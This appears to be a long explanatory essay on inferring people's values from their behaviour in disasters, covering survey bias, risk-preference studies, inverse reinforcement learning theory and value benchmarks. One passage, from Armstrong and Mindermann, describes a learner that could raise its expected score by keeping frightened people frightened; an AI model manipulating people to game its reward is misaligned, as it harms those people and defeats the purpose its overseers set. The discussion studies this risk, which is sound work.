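If the company knew the chance that each kind of phone would keep working, it could correct for the missing ones. Dividing 540 by 0.9 and 180 by 0.45 gives the true numbers, 600 and 400. But the company can't work out those chances from the phones it can still track, because it doesn't know where the others went. It would need another source, such as shelter arrival lists or a household survey.

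Posts on social media are more selective still, because someone has to decide an event is worth posting. Suppose that after a flood there are 2,000 acts of sharing food or water and 20 thefts from shops. If people post 1 percent of the acts of sharing and half of the thefts, the learner sees 20 acts of sharing and 10 thefts. Sharing was 100 times as common as theft but appears only twice as common. If thousands of people then repost one video of a theft, and the learner counts each copy as a new event, theft will seem far more common than sharing.

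Whether people post also depends on how the disaster affected them. Someone stranded on a roof may save the last of her phone battery to call her sister, while someone in a dry hotel has all evening to write about the flood. A learner that judged the town by its posts could end up studying the people in least danger.

Reactivity can also affect posts. A man who films himself handing out bottles of water knows he has an audience, and may have gone out partly for that reason. The video is evidence that people got water, but weaker evidence of why he gave it to them. A neighbor who handed out just as many bottles without telling anyone would not appear in the data.

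## Whether values seen in an emergency hold outside it

After a flood, a man hands out water to his neighbors and tells nobody about it. He could have stayed at home, nobody threatened him and he had no audience, so a learner can reasonably infer that he wanted to help. It still doesn't know whether he will want to help on an ordinary Tuesday in March. There are three possibilities:

- His values never changed. He helped because his neighbors had no water, and in March they have taps.
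- The flood changed his values for a while. He cared about the whole street until the water went down, and then went back to caring mostly about his family.
- The flood changed his values for good.

If a man's values did not change during a flood, a learner can apply what it learned from his behavior then to ordinary life, as long as it allows for the different circumstances. If his values changed only temporarily, the record of that behavior will soon overstate how much he cares. If they changed permanently, the record will continue to describe him well, but it may be wrong about people who have never been through a flood.

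### Taking food from a closed shop

To separate changed circumstances from changed values, a learner can split a reward into features and weights. The features are what an option would bring about, and the weights are how much the person cares about each of them. For a woman deciding whether to take food from a closed shop, the reward might be:

```
r(take) = a × (benefit to her) − b × (loss to the owner)
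```

Leaving the food has a reward of 0. Her weights are a = 1 and b = 2, so she counts the owner's loss twice as heavily as her own benefit. On an ordinary evening, another shop will open in the morning, and the owner could have sold the food. Three days after a flood, her children are hungry, and most of the food will spoil anyway.

| | Benefit to her | Loss to the owner | r(take) | Chance she takes it (β = 1) |
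|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary evening | 1 | 2 | −3 | 5% |
| After the flood | 8 | 1 | 6 | over 99% |

Her behavior reverses although her weights stay the same. A learner that had no information about the flood would use the features of an ordinary evening, so it would have to change the weights to explain what she did. If it kept *a* at 1, it would need *b* to be −2.5, which would mean she likes the owner to lose money. It would then predict that she robs shops all year.

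Her weights might also really have changed. Three frightening days could have cut *b* from 2 to 0.5, but she would take the food at either value, so the learner can't tell from that act whether *b* changed. A television in the same shop would be a better test. If it is worth 3 to her and the owner would lose 4, she almost certainly leaves it when *b* is 2, but takes it 73 percent of the time when *b* is 0.5. To find out whether a change lasted, the learner would have to see what she does once the shops reopen.

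### How long solidarity lasts

Accounts that divide a disaster's aftermath into phases usually say the most altruistic period lasts a few weeks. American training materials for disaster counselors call this period the "honeymoon" and describe a period of disillusionment after it. The psychologists James Pennebaker and Kent Harber described a similar sequence after the 1989 earthquake near San Francisco. People talked about the earthquake constantly for two or three weeks, then much less, although they kept thinking about it. But how much people talked is only indirect evidence of how long they kept helping.

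A decline in helping after an emergency also doesn't show that people care less. When the power comes back after an outage, fewer people need their neighbors to cook for them, and the neighbors who were cooking have to go back to work.

Early in the pandemic, between March and May 2020, people in the UK set up more than 4,300 mutual aid groups with about three million members, who shopped for neighbors and collected their prescriptions. For *‘All together now’*, Cocking, Vestergren and colleagues (2023) interviewed 17 people in south-east England who had helped during the first lockdown. The helpers said they intended to help again if needed. Obstacles in their circumstances, more than a loss of motivation, kept people from continuing.

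That fits the idea that their values stayed the same while their circumstances changed. However, the interviews took place in July and August 2020, only a few months after the lockdown began, and people who intend to help do not always do so. The volunteers were also unusual. Ten of the 17 had volunteered before the pandemic, and most had worked in public services or in health and social care.

Circumstances can also change permanently even if values don't. One of the volunteers, Max, had moved to a new street just before the lockdown and knew almost nobody there. By the summer, Max knew nearly everyone by name. Someone who knows the neighbors will hear when one is ill, and may help more often for years without caring about people more than before.

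After the 2017 Manchester bombing, people drew on a loyalty to their city that they already had. On May 22, a man detonated a bomb at the end of a pop concert, killing 22 people and injuring more than a thousand. For *Manchester stands united*, Hart, Stevenson and Kellezi (2026) interviewed 18 residents who had not been at the concert and did not know anyone who was seriously hurt. The residents already believed that their city was diverse and had survived worse. They interpreted the attack through those beliefs, and they said this helped them cope and recover together.

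The interviews took place almost two years after the bombing, so the residents' sense of belonging evidently lasted beyond the first few weeks. But nobody had interviewed the same people in 2016. They may have felt just as attached to Manchester then, or they may have remembered their earlier attachment as stronger than it was.

### Risk-taking after disasters

Risk-taking is easier to compare than solidarity because researchers can offer everyone the same gamble, but the best-known studies have conflicting results on whether disasters make people more cautious or bolder.

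Cameron and Shah (2013), in *Risk-Taking Behavior in the Wake of Natural Disasters*, found that people in villages with a recent disaster were more cautious. In October 2008, they offered about 1,550 people in 120 Indonesian villages a choice of six gambles for real money. The safest paid about a day's wage for certain, and the riskier ones could pay up to four days' wages. Overall, 17 percent of people chose one of the two riskiest gambles. People in villages that had a flood or earthquake in the previous three years were 7 percentage points less likely to do so. Only about a dozen of the villages had been hit, so the estimate depends heavily on those few.

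This looks like a change in values, but beliefs about risk could also explain it. In a later survey, people who had been through a flood estimated, on average, a 42.6 percent chance of another in the next year. Other villagers estimated 12 percent, and the true figure was about 3 percent.

Expecting a flood can make someone more cautious about an unrelated gamble. Suppose a farmer has savings worth 20 days' wages, which a flood would reduce to half a day's wage. She can take one day's wage for certain, or toss a coin for three days' wages or nothing. Extra money matters less to her the more she has, and the value she puts on it rises with the logarithm of her total. She should then toss the coin if she thinks the chance of a flood is below about 14 percent, and take the certain payment if she thinks it is higher. Raising her estimate from 12 to 42.6 percent would therefore change her choice,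 even though her attitude to money stayed the same.

Cameron and Shah think changed beliefs explain at least part of their result, but they can't rule out changed preferences. The distinction matters to a learner because telling the farmer the true risk of a flood might undo the effect of a changed belief, but it probably wouldn't undo the effect of a changed preference.

Some people in Japan became more willing to take risks after the earthquake of March 2011. *Do Risk Preferences Change?* (Hanaoka, Shigeoka and Watanabe, 2015) uses a national survey that asked 3,221 people the same question shortly before the earthquake and again ten or eleven months after it. The question was how much they would pay for a lottery ticket with an even chance of winning 100,000 yen (about $1,000). The answers from before the earthquake imply an average of about 13,000 yen for men and 6,600 for women.

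Where the shaking was strong enough to frighten many people, a tenfold increase in its force raised what men would pay by about 3,000 yen, roughly half the original gap between men and women. Men in the hardest-hit places also gambled more in real life. Women's answers showed no reliable change. The effect on men was almost as large five years later, so it was probably not a passing mood. However, the survey included hardly any places flooded by the tsunami and none of the towns directly affected by the Fukushima nuclear accident, so it may not describe the people who lost most.

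The risk preferences of Hurricane Katrina evacuees may have depended on how soon after the storm they were measured. Eckel, El-Gamal and Wilson (2009), in *Risk loving after the storm*, studied evacuees soon after they arrived in Houston, a different sample of evacuees a year later, and similar people who already lived in Houston. The first sample had a strong preference for risk that the usual statistical methods could not explain, and the women in it were more drawn to risk than the men. In the later sample, women were slightly more cautious than men, as they were among the Houston residents. Eckel and colleagues attribute the early results to trauma and stress.

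That looks like a temporary change, which would be a serious problem for a learner whose data came from the first few weeks. But the two samples consisted of different evacuees, and those whom researchers could find a year later may always have been more cautious.

### What a second survey of the same people can settle

Panel data, collected by questioning the same people more than once, avoid this problem. In a made-up example, before an earthquake, men in the town it will hit would pay 10,000 yen for the lottery ticket, and men in a distant town would pay 13,000. Afterward, both groups would pay 13,000. Researchers who surveyed the towns only after the earthquake would find no difference between them and conclude that the earthquake had no effect. Panel data would show that the men in the damaged town were willing to pay 3,000 yen more than before.

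Similarly, in Japan, the effect on men disappeared when Hanaoka and colleagues used only the answers from after the earthquake. They also found that, before the earthquake, cautious people tended to live in places where the government thought a major earthquake less likely. With a single survey, they could not have separated this existing difference from the earthquake's effect.

A panel survey can also show who left. If the most cautious residents move away after a disaster, the town will look bolder even if nobody has changed. In Japan, the men who moved had been about as cautious as those who stayed.

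The panel still needs to include people the disaster did not affect, because answers can change between surveys for other reasons. Even moral judgments vary when researchers ask people the same questions again.

But a panel does not automatically separate values from beliefs. The lottery had the same odds both times, so the men's choices did not change simply because they saw the ticket differently. They might have become more worried about earthquakes, as the Indonesian villagers were about floods, but on Cameron and Shah's account that should have made them more cautious, so it poorly explains why they became bolder. In Indonesia, the villagers' beliefs gave them reason to be cautious and they chose cautious gambles, so even a panel would have needed to measure beliefs as well as choices to separate beliefs from values.

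### Cooperation after war

Researchers have followed the effects of war for many years. Bauer, Blattman and colleagues (2016), in *Can War Foster Cooperation?*, reanalyzed 16 studies that compared people who had experienced more or less violence in the same war. People who had experienced more violence were slightly more cooperative overall, by 0.07 to 0.08 standard deviations, enough to move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd. The effect did not fade with time, although this finding comes from comparing different people rather than following the same people as they aged.

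Exposure to violence made people more generous mainly toward their own group. In games with real rewards, it raised generous and cooperative behavior toward members of the same village or group by about 0.25 standard deviations. The increase toward outsiders was 0.04 and could easily be chance. Eight years after Sierra Leone's civil war, direct victims were 23 percentage points less likely than non-victims to make selfish choices when sharing with someone from their own village. They treated people from a distant village much as non-victims did.

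War could produce this pattern without changing anyone's values. A family that has lost its savings depends more on its neighbors and has good reason to join local groups and be seen to help. Bauer and colleagues note that few studies had considered this explanation. It fits results from the dictator game less well, because giving money anonymously brings no reward. The people exposed to violence may also have been more cooperative to begin with, since cooperative people may be more likely to join a village defense force and get hurt.

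Barceló (2025), in *Attitudinal and Behavioral Legacies of Wartime Violence*, revisited the question with 172 studies from more than 50 countries, far more than the 16 earlier studies. People exposed to violence still joined more social groups, by 0.07 standard deviations, though studies that found no effect may have been less likely to be published. Exposure did not increase altruism, trust or voting, but it consistently increased loyalty to people's own side and hostility toward the former enemy. These results make a general increase in kindness after war look doubtful.

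The results also depend on how researchers measure exposure to violence. Barceló found that effects were often stronger when people reported their own experience of violence than when researchers used outside records. In Ukraine, *Conflict and social capital* (2025) found that recorded war events were associated with less helpful behavior, while people who felt they had experienced more of the war were more helpful. People who care a great deal about others may notice and remember more of what happened around them, in which case their concern would explain the exposure they report rather than result from it.

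*Does War Foster Cooperation or Parochialism?* comes closer to isolating a change in values. It uses a natural experiment among Turkish conscripts, who had no special need for their neighbors' protection or financial help. Exposure to violence did not make these men more cooperative, but it did make them favor their own group more. So part of the cooperation seen in other countries may have been a response to need, while the stronger preference for one's own group seems to be a lasting change in values.

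### Is the emergency self the better guide?

Some writers think we should judge what people value by how they act in emergencies rather than in ordinary life, the standard used so far. Charles Fritz, one of the first American disaster sociologists, argued in 1961 that everyday life leaves many people isolated and unsure of their purpose. He thought a disaster gives them a shared danger and obvious work to do, and makes differences in status matter less for a while. Rebecca Solnit's *A Paradise Built in Hell* (2009) develops a similar view, describing people who remember disasters with something close to joy because they found a community they had been missing. On this view, people want solidarity all along, but daily life suppresses it.

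The pandemic interviews offer some support. Toni, another volunteer, had moved to Brighton and found it hard to get into local circles, despite thinking it was a friendly town. Helping during the lockdown finally gave Toni a way in. Toni seems to have wanted to belong before the pandemic, but someone observing Toni's ordinary weeks could easily have missed that.

If Fritz and Solnit are right, people's values stay the same and an emergency gives them a chance to act on them. A learner should then treat how people behave in an emergency as serious evidence of what they want, but not as a prediction of how they will behave once that chance has gone. The argument is weaker where an emergency changes the values themselves. A man who comes home from a war loyal to his own group and hostile to another may have acquired those attitudes during the war.

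Even a value that people endorse on reflection may be right for a crisis and wrong as a general rule. The woman who took food from the closed shop might say, years later, that she would do it again. She probably endorses a rule with conditions, such as "take food if your children are hungry and nobody is there to sell it." She can hold that rule all her life and act on it only once. A learner that drops the conditions will infer that she thinks people may take food whenever a shop is closed. She would reject that rule, partly because nobody would stock a shop under it, which would leave no food to take after the next flood.

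## Whether a better model of people could correct the record

A learner stops misreading the woman in the closed shop, the clerk at the rally and the family without a car once it knows about the hunger, the penalty or the missing car. This suggests that a learner with a good enough model of people, including how fear and haste affect them, might correct the whole record by itself. It might even learn that model from the record.

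The last part of the plan fails without assumptions that no amount of observation can supply. Whether the rest works depends on how good the model of people has to be.

### One act, many explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide a person into two parts: his reward function, R, and a planner, p, their name for whatever turns wants into actions, including his habits, biases and fears. Together they produce a policy, π, which lists what he would do in every situation:

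```
p(R) = π
```

An observer can see at most the policy, π. Armstrong and Mindermann generously assume that the learner knows all of it, including what the person would do in fires that never happen. The learner then has to work out both p and R from π.

Imagine a man who wakes in a burning house and runs out alone, leaving his brother asleep upstairs. Here are three explanations:

| | Reward for running | Reward for going upstairs | How he decides |
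|---|---|---|---|
| Rational and selfish | 1 | 0 | Takes the option with the higher reward |
| Caring but overwhelmed | 0 | 1 | Runs, whatever the rewards are |
| Perfectly anti-rational | −1 | 0 | Takes the option with the lower reward |

All three predict that he runs. The overwhelmed man's planner ignores his rewards, so it would predict this whether he loved his brother, hated him or wanted nothing at all. For every policy, there is a planner of this kind that produces it from any reward function, so behavior alone cannot rule out any reward function.

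Watching the man for longer might not settle how much he cares about his brother. Perhaps he has driven his brother to the hospital every week for years. A learner could conclude that he cares about his brother and that the fire overwhelmed him, or that he chose rationally in both cases and cares enough to give up a morning but not enough to risk his life. Observing people in enough different situations would remove the ambiguity that matters if they always chose perfectly, but it might not if they may also be irrational.

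This ignorance can lead to large losses. Suppose a rescue robot has time to fetch either the brother or a box of savings, and knows only that the man values one of them at 1 and the other at 0. If it fetches the brother, it risks losing 1. If it tosses a coin, its expected loss is 0.5, and no other plan has a better worst case. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general theorem that, whatever a learner does, it would have at least half of the largest possible loss under some reward function it cannot rule out.

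### Why the simplest explanation may be false

When several explanations fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would write the explanation out. Their argument that this doesn't help has three steps:

1. Any planner and reward function that fit the man's behavior contain his whole policy between them, because running the planner on the reward function produces it. So no explanation can be much shorter than the policy.
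2. Some absurd explanations are barely longer than the policy. One is that he wants nothing and simply follows the policy. Another is that all he ever wants is to do what the policy lists, and he always does what he wants. A third reverses both parts, so that he wants to avoid whatever the policy lists but always does what he wants least.
3. A sensible explanation has to add a lot of detail, such as how much smoke it takes before he stops thinking of his brother, and which of his choices were mistakes.

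If the policy took 1,000 lines of code, the absurd explanations might take 1,005 and the sensible one 1,300. A learner that selected for short programs would end up with an absurd explanation.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove the first two steps, assuming a programming language that can express such basic operations briefly. The third is a conjecture, which they support by pointing out that judgments about what is rational differ between cultures and individuals, and that how people assess their own values can change with the order of the questions. A single true explanation would have to settle all of these disagreements.

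But the conclusion holds even if the conjecture is false. If every reward in the sensible explanation is reversed and the planner seeks low rewards instead of high ones, the new explanation predicts exactly the same behavior and is only a couple of minus signs longer. So even if simplicity favored the explanation that a man loves his brother, it would give almost equal support to the explanation that he wants his brother dead and is very bad at bringing that about. Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not solve the problem.

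People manage to judge each other anyway. If the man stood on the lawn screaming his brother's name, most of his neighbors would say he had been terrified rather than callous. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. They call these normative assumptions and argue that nobody can deduce them from observations alone. One example is "people rarely want their brothers to burn." Another is "what a man does in terror counts for less than what he stands by later." This second assumption is close to the definition of considered values, and it makes the man's later testimony relevant.

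They hope that a few such assumptions would be enough for a learner to infer the rest from data, so their result still leaves hope of inferring values. But whoever builds the learner has to decide what counts as a mistake, and should acknowledge making that choice.

Examining how a person reached a decision could also help. In one example, Alice has a strong hand at poker and stays in the game. She may want Bob's money and think her cards are better than his. Or she may be in love with him, want him to win, and judge from his confidence that he will. If Alice were a computer program, an observer could read her code to see whether she relied on the cards or on Bob's manner, but only if labels such as "probability of winning" meant what they seem to mean. For a human Alice, someone would have to work out what each part of her brain represents.

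The same ambiguity arises when people are manipulated or coerced. Their wants may have changed, or they may want the same things but no longer act on them, and their behavior fits both explanations equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that a learner with the power to influence people could exploit this. Suppose frightened people act as if they want only the nearest exit. A learner that assigned some probability to this being all they want could raise its expected score by keeping them frightened, because an exit is easy to provide.

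### Which errors a learner can tolerate

Any assumptions the developers add will be partly wrong, so it matters whether a small error in the model of people leads to only a small error in the inferred values.

A man on the second floor of a burning building can take the stairs, wait at the window for firefighters, or jump. He prefers them in that order, but fear makes his choices erratic. Across many such fires, he would take the stairs 60 percent of the time, jump 30 percent and wait 10 percent. A learner using the noisy-rational model would correctly infer that he likes the stairs best, but wrongly infer that he would rather jump than wait. The second inference does harm only if the stairs are blocked.

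Skalse and Abate prove a general version of this. If a learner only needs to know the best course of action, the noisy-rational model works for anyone who takes the best option most often and every other option sometimes. If it needs the full ranking, it can safely be wrong only about β, which sets how consistently people choose better options. A model in which people always choose optimally tolerates no errors.

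Fear can violate even the weaker condition. If the man who left his brother was overwhelmed by fear, he would run in most fires even though he ranks going upstairs higher, and the learner would be wrong about his first choice too.

A later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), studies errors in two other parts of the model: the discount rate, which sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay, and the chance that each action leads to each outcome. An arbitrarily small error in either can lead the learner to infer a reward function almost unrelated to the true one.

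Suppose a learner assumes that someone values tomorrow's rewards at 90 percent of today's. At that rate, a loss of 90 today and a gain of 100 tomorrow cancel out, so the learner can add both to her reward function without changing any of its predictions, and no data will lead it to remove them. But if she actually values tomorrow's rewards at 91 percent, the loss and gain together are worth 1 to her, as much as the difference between staying and leaving in the first hurricane example. If they were 9,000 and 10,000, they would be worth 100.

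This is a worst case. It shows that a learner can end up this far from the truth, not that learners usually do. Excluding such strange reward functions might avoid the problem, as long as the true one isn't excluded too. But both parts of the model are hard to get right in an emergency. Estimates of how people discount the future vary widely even for ordinary life, and the Indonesian villagers who had been through a flood greatly overestimated the chance of another.

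Small errors in the record can be as damaging as small errors in the model, because people with very different values can behave almost identically. The shopkeeper who smelled smoke would stay to rescue his neighbor's money in about one in 180 million fires if he was careless about it, and in about one in 22,000 if he was scrupulous. If a clerk wrote "stayed" by mistake in one of every 22,000 reports, careless shopkeepers would look scrupulous.

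### When a better model gives a better answer

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) reach a more hopeful conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, although they also start with a negative result. They prove that for any set of observed actions, a person could differ very slightly from the learner's model and still lead the learner to a badly wrong reward function.

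The proof relies on a person whose quirks coincide with the data. For instance, a woman picks numbers between 0 and 1 and prefers low ones, but has a weakness for exactly 0.9. The weakness covers such a narrow range that a model without it describes her almost perfectly. But if the only number in the data is 0.9, a learner using that model will infer that she prefers high numbers. Hong and colleagues consider such a coincidence unlikely in practice, which seems right.

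They then prove that under a further condition, the expected squared error in the inferred reward is at most a constant multiple of the average error in the model. Halving the model's error then halves this upper bound. The condition, called strong log-concavity, roughly means that as someone cares more about an outcome, an action that has become less likely does not become more likely again. For example, someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla will not switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better.

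Fear could violate this condition. A father who cares little about his daughter might stand outside the burning house and do nothing. One who cares more would go in. One who cares even more might be so terrified for her that he freezes. As the father's care increases, he becomes less likely to stand still, then more likely. A learner that saw him standing there could infer that he cares very little or very much, and a slightly wrong model could lead it to the wrong conclusion.

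Hong and colleagues also tested their idea on people. Ten volunteers played a game that involved landing a spacecraft on a pad, and the learner tried to infer the pad's position from their flying. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The researchers started with a model of a nearly perfect pilot and gradually made it more like the real players. As the model improved, so did the learner's estimate of the pad's position, and there was no sign that a small error in the model caused a large error in the estimate.

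Skalse and Abate object that this analysis assumes only one reward function fits the data best, which is rarely true, and that it doesn't establish how often the log-concavity condition holds. The analysis also measures error by how far apart the numbers in two reward functions are, which can be a small distance even when the two rank everything in opposite orders. For example, rewards of 0.01 for staying and 0 for leaving are very close to rewards of 0 for staying and 0.01 for leaving, but staying is better under the first set and leaving is better under the second.

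The two papers disagree less than they seem to. In the landing game, the learner had to find one number, and the researchers knew the right answer. Skalse and Abate's warnings apply when a learner has to find an entire reward function with few restrictions. Inferring what people value from how they act in a fire is closer to the second problem, and nobody knows the right answer.

### Learning how people go wrong

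A learner could try to find a person's bias in the data instead of assuming a particular one. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, using simulated people who moved around small mazes containing rewards and penalties. Some chose perfectly. Others were shortsighted, overconfident, too cautious or easily tempted by a small reward nearby, and each type also had a version that made random errors.

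To get around Armstrong and Mindermann's result, Shah and colleagues assumed that a person makes decisions the same way across similar mazes. They then added one of two assumptions, either that the person chooses nearly perfectly or that the learner knows what the person wanted in some of the mazes.

The table compares five approaches. The middle column shows the share of the possible reward that the learner could earn for people by acting on what it had inferred, averaged over all 12 types. The last column shows how often, in mazes with new walls, the learner predicted the moves of the person who chose perfectly.

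| Approach | Reward earned (%) | Moves predicted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Assume perfect choice | 67.0 | 61.3 |
| Assume noisy-rational choice | 79.7 | 59.8 |
| Learn the bias, with some wants known | 89.5 | 62.0 |
| Learn the bias, starting from near-perfect choice | 86.4 | 63.6 |
| Learn bias and wants together from scratch | 2.6 | 72.4 |

Learning the bias worked better on average than assuming the wrong one, so the added assumptions helped. The learner without them, in the last row, predicted people's moves best but earned them almost nothing, because it had found a planner and a reward function that together fit the behavior, though each was wrong.

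To learn a bias, Shah and colleagues had to use a neural network that only approximates planning. For the person who chose perfectly, an exact model of planning earned 98 percent of the possible reward, and the network earned about 87 percent. They conclude that the loss from approximating outweighed the benefit of learning the bias, although better networks could change that.

Applying the method to emergencies would be harder still. A learner could be trained on decisions from ordinary days, when people's wants are easier to guess, but people may decide differently in a burning house. It would need cases in which people were frightened and their goals were already known. Firefighters' training might provide some. If an instructor tells trainees to find a dummy in a smoke-filled room, the goal is known, so their wrong turns show how smoke and hurry affect their decisions. But trainees may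 be less frightened than people in a real fire, because they know that no one's life depends on finding the dummy and that the instructor will stop the exercise if someone gets into trouble.

### When mistakes are informative

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found that a learner can sometimes infer more from an irrational person than from a rational one, if it models the irrationality correctly.

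In one of their simulations, a driver had one of four sets of preferences, which differed in how much the driver cared about speed. A farsighted driver merged smoothly into traffic with all four, so watching this driver removed less than 1 percent of the learner's uncertainty about the preferences. A shortsighted driver went off the road to overtake when speed mattered a lot and merged when it mattered less, so watching this driver removed about half of the uncertainty.

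Fear might have a similar effect. A calm man who loves his brother might run outside and call the fire department if he thinks that gives his brother the best chance. A calm man who doesn't care about his brother would also run outside. But if both men were frightened and had forgotten that firefighters exist, the one who loves his brother might run upstairs while the other ran outside. This somewhat supports the old idea that emergencies show what people value, as long as the learner knows what fear does to people.

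The same behavior can badly mislead a learner that doesn't account for the person's bias. Chan and colleagues found that treating a biased person as noisy-rational could be worse than making no inference and keeping the initial guess. In many cases, a learner that knew the type of bias but not its strength still did much better than one that assumed noisy rationality.

All these people were simulated because, as Chan and colleagues explain, testing the method on real people would require knowing what those people wanted. To find that out, researchers would have to make assumptions about how people's wants relate to their behavior or their answers. If those assumptions were wrong, the test could not expose the error.

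### Observing the same person under different constraints

A learner can narrow down what someone might value by seeing what they do when the options or risks change. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) notes that Cao and colleagues showed that combining several environments makes a reward function less ambiguous. Their work assumed a particular model of how people choose.

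Suppose the father who went back into the fire would have refused if the risk to himself had been 40 percent instead of 10. If he weighed only the risks, the two choices would show that he valued his daughter's life at between a fifth and four fifths of his own. A few more cases would narrow the range.

But he may have stayed outside in the second case because a bigger fire frightened him more. He could then value his daughter's life above his own, and the upper limit of four fifths would be wrong. To separate fear from values, the learner would need cases that are equally dangerous but not equally frightening. For example, he might go in at a 40 percent risk when the danger is carbon monoxide, which he can't see or smell, and stay outside at the same risk when he can see flames. That would suggest that fear kept him out, if he believed the risks were equal and the sight of flames doesn't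 change how much he values his daughter.

Comparisons like this can greatly narrow the answer once the learner has a model of how people choose. But the learner can't use them to determine which model is right. A perfectly anti-rational father could behave in exactly the same way in every one of these cases, so the learner can only rule him out by assumption.

Hardly anyone is in several fires, so in practice a learner would have to either combine cases from different people and assume that they share the same values, or ask people what they would do, which is not the same as observing what they do.

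### Accurate predictions without values

Emergency planners often need to know what people will do, but not what they value. To decide how many buses to send, for example, a city needs to know how many people will board them. FLARE, a system that Chen, Wang and colleagues describe in *From Perceptions to Decisions* (2025), predicts whether people will evacuate from a wildfire. It combines a language model with psychological theories of how people perceive threats. On survey data from three groups of wildfire survivors, it performed about 20 percent better on average than traditional models based on such theories.

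Such predictions are useful, but correctly predicting that a family without a car will stay doesn't show whether they wanted to leave. Similarly, a simulation in which language models play the residents could match when real families left and which roads they took, but still get their reasons wrong.

A study of road users shows how separate the two goals can be. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) used records of 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 overtaking on a simulated highway. Standard methods assume that people always plan far ahead. The new method lets how far they look ahead vary with the situation, which is more realistic and could matter a lot for someone facing sudden danger. The table shows how often each method predicted the next action.

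| Method | Crossing a road (%) | Overtaking (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard inverse reinforcement learning | 54.9 | 62.9 |
| With changing foresight | 64.7 | 71.8 |
| Imitation, with no reward function | 68.9 | 79.4 |

The better model of planning raised accuracy by about nine or ten points but hardly changed the estimate of what people wanted. The reward functions from the first two methods had correlations of about 0.75 for crossing and 0.86 for overtaking, nearly as high as those between repeated runs of a single method. The most accurate method produced no estimate of what people wanted.

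Kim and colleagues found a difference between what people did and what the learner inferred they wanted. They sorted the road crossings into ten kinds of situation. The inferred reward favored moving forward in all ten, although in six of them the participants stood still more often than they moved forward. The learner attributed their waiting to planning, perhaps correctly, since someone can want to cross and still wait for a gap in the traffic. But its accuracy at predicting when they waited doesn't show that this explanation is correct.

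### Values and the things that accompany them

Language models learn a lot about people from text and examples of their choices. When two things always occur together in those examples, a model may learn the wrong one. Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025) built the *Deep Value Benchmark* to measure how often this happens.

First, they show a model a series of choices in which a value always appears with a superficial feature. For example, a user might always choose formally worded options that avoid harm over informally worded ones that promote justice. Then they switch the pairing, so the model has to predict whether the user will choose an informal option that avoids harm or a formal one that promotes justice. If the model picks the option that avoids harm, it has followed the value.

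The nine models tested followed the value only 30 percent of the time on average. Each did worse than the 50 percent expected from guessing, and larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better. The examples fit a love of formal language just as well as a wish to avoid harm, so the models were not necessarily wrong about the user. But most people would guess that someone cares more about harm than about tone, a normative assumption that the models mostly did not make.

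In emergency data, a threat could have the same role as the formal language. Suppose every record in a model's training data describes parents who took their children out of a flood zone after officials threatened to fine anyone who stayed. The parents both protected their children and obeyed a threat, so the records fit either motive. The model might have to predict what the same parents will do when officials threaten to fine anyone who leaves a shelter that has started to flood. It will expect them to leave if it has learned that they protect their children, but to stay if it has learned that they obey threats. In the second case, a system that relied on that prediction might advise them to stay.

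We can't infer from the benchmark's score how often models would make this mistake, because they may treat a threat differently from a matter of style. To avoid the mistake, a model would need examples in which the two motives lead to different acts, such as parents who defied an order to get their children out, or who ignored a fine when the children were already safe with their grandmother.

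## What asking people afterwards can add

A learner that can't tell whether parents were protecting their children or avoiding a fine could ask them. A few months after the flood, the parents are safe and calm, know more about what happened and have had time to think, so they are close to the conditions in which people form considered values. They can also give reasons that a record of their movements wouldn't show, as the people who stayed through Katrina did. But people can give the same answer to "would you do it again?" and mean very different things.

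### Four kinds of answer

Suppose a man drives away from a bushfire with his children and doesn't stop for an elderly neighbor, who gets out later with someone else. If an interviewer asks him about it, he might give any of these answers:

| Kind of answer | What he says | What a learner can take from it |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsed | "I'd do it again. I had the kids in the car." | He put his children's safety first and accepts that priority |
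| Regretted | "I should have stopped." | The act may be a poor guide to his values, depending on why he regrets it |
| Excused | "I'd never normally leave her, but the road was about to close." | He follows a rule with a condition, and the condition held that day |
| Not experienced as a choice | "I was on the highway before I thought of her." | The act shows how he behaves when frightened, but little about his priorities |

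If a man who fled a fire without stopping later regrets it, it helps to ask why. If he has since learned that the fire was an hour away, he was wrong about the facts, and his values may be the same as before. If he knew at the time that he could safely stop, and now thinks he should have, what he did conflicts with what he endorses.

Someone who excuses an act might still repeat it in the same circumstances, so he would also say he'd do it again. The interviewer could ask what he would have done with ten more minutes, and his answer would suggest how much the act depended on the road closing.

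Many people don't remember making a choice. In *Feelings, Thoughts, and Behaviors During Disaster*, a study of 125 survivors of European disasters, about half said they had reacted calmly and rationally, and the other half said they had acted automatically. An automatic act can still fit a person's values, so it is worth asking whether he is glad he did it. "I had no choice" is ambiguous. A man trapped by a fallen tree means it literally, but a father who stayed with his son, as Anthony Mitchell did, may mean he would never have considered leaving.

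### What survivors of Black Saturday said

On Black Saturday, February 7, 2009, bushfires in Victoria, Australia, killed 173 people and destroyed more than 2,000 homes. *Victorian 2009 Bushfire Research Response* (Whittaker, Haynes and colleagues, 2010) analyzed 1,104 replies to a questionnaire sent to about 6,000 affected households. Of the people who left before or when the fire arrived, 77 percent said they would leave again in a similar fire. Of those who stayed, 78 percent said they would stay and protect their property again.

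This suggests that most of those who left and most of those who stayed stood by what they did. But the question was about the next fire, so a "no" could mean different things. The 99 leavers who would not do the same again may have meant they would stay and fight the fire, or that they would leave sooner, since about half of all leavers thought they had left late. The questionnaire asked for their reasons, but the published results give only the counts. Among those who stayed, 12 percent did so mainly because it was too late to leave or they had tried and failed. If they said they would stay next time, they were endorsing a plan they had not chosen the first time.

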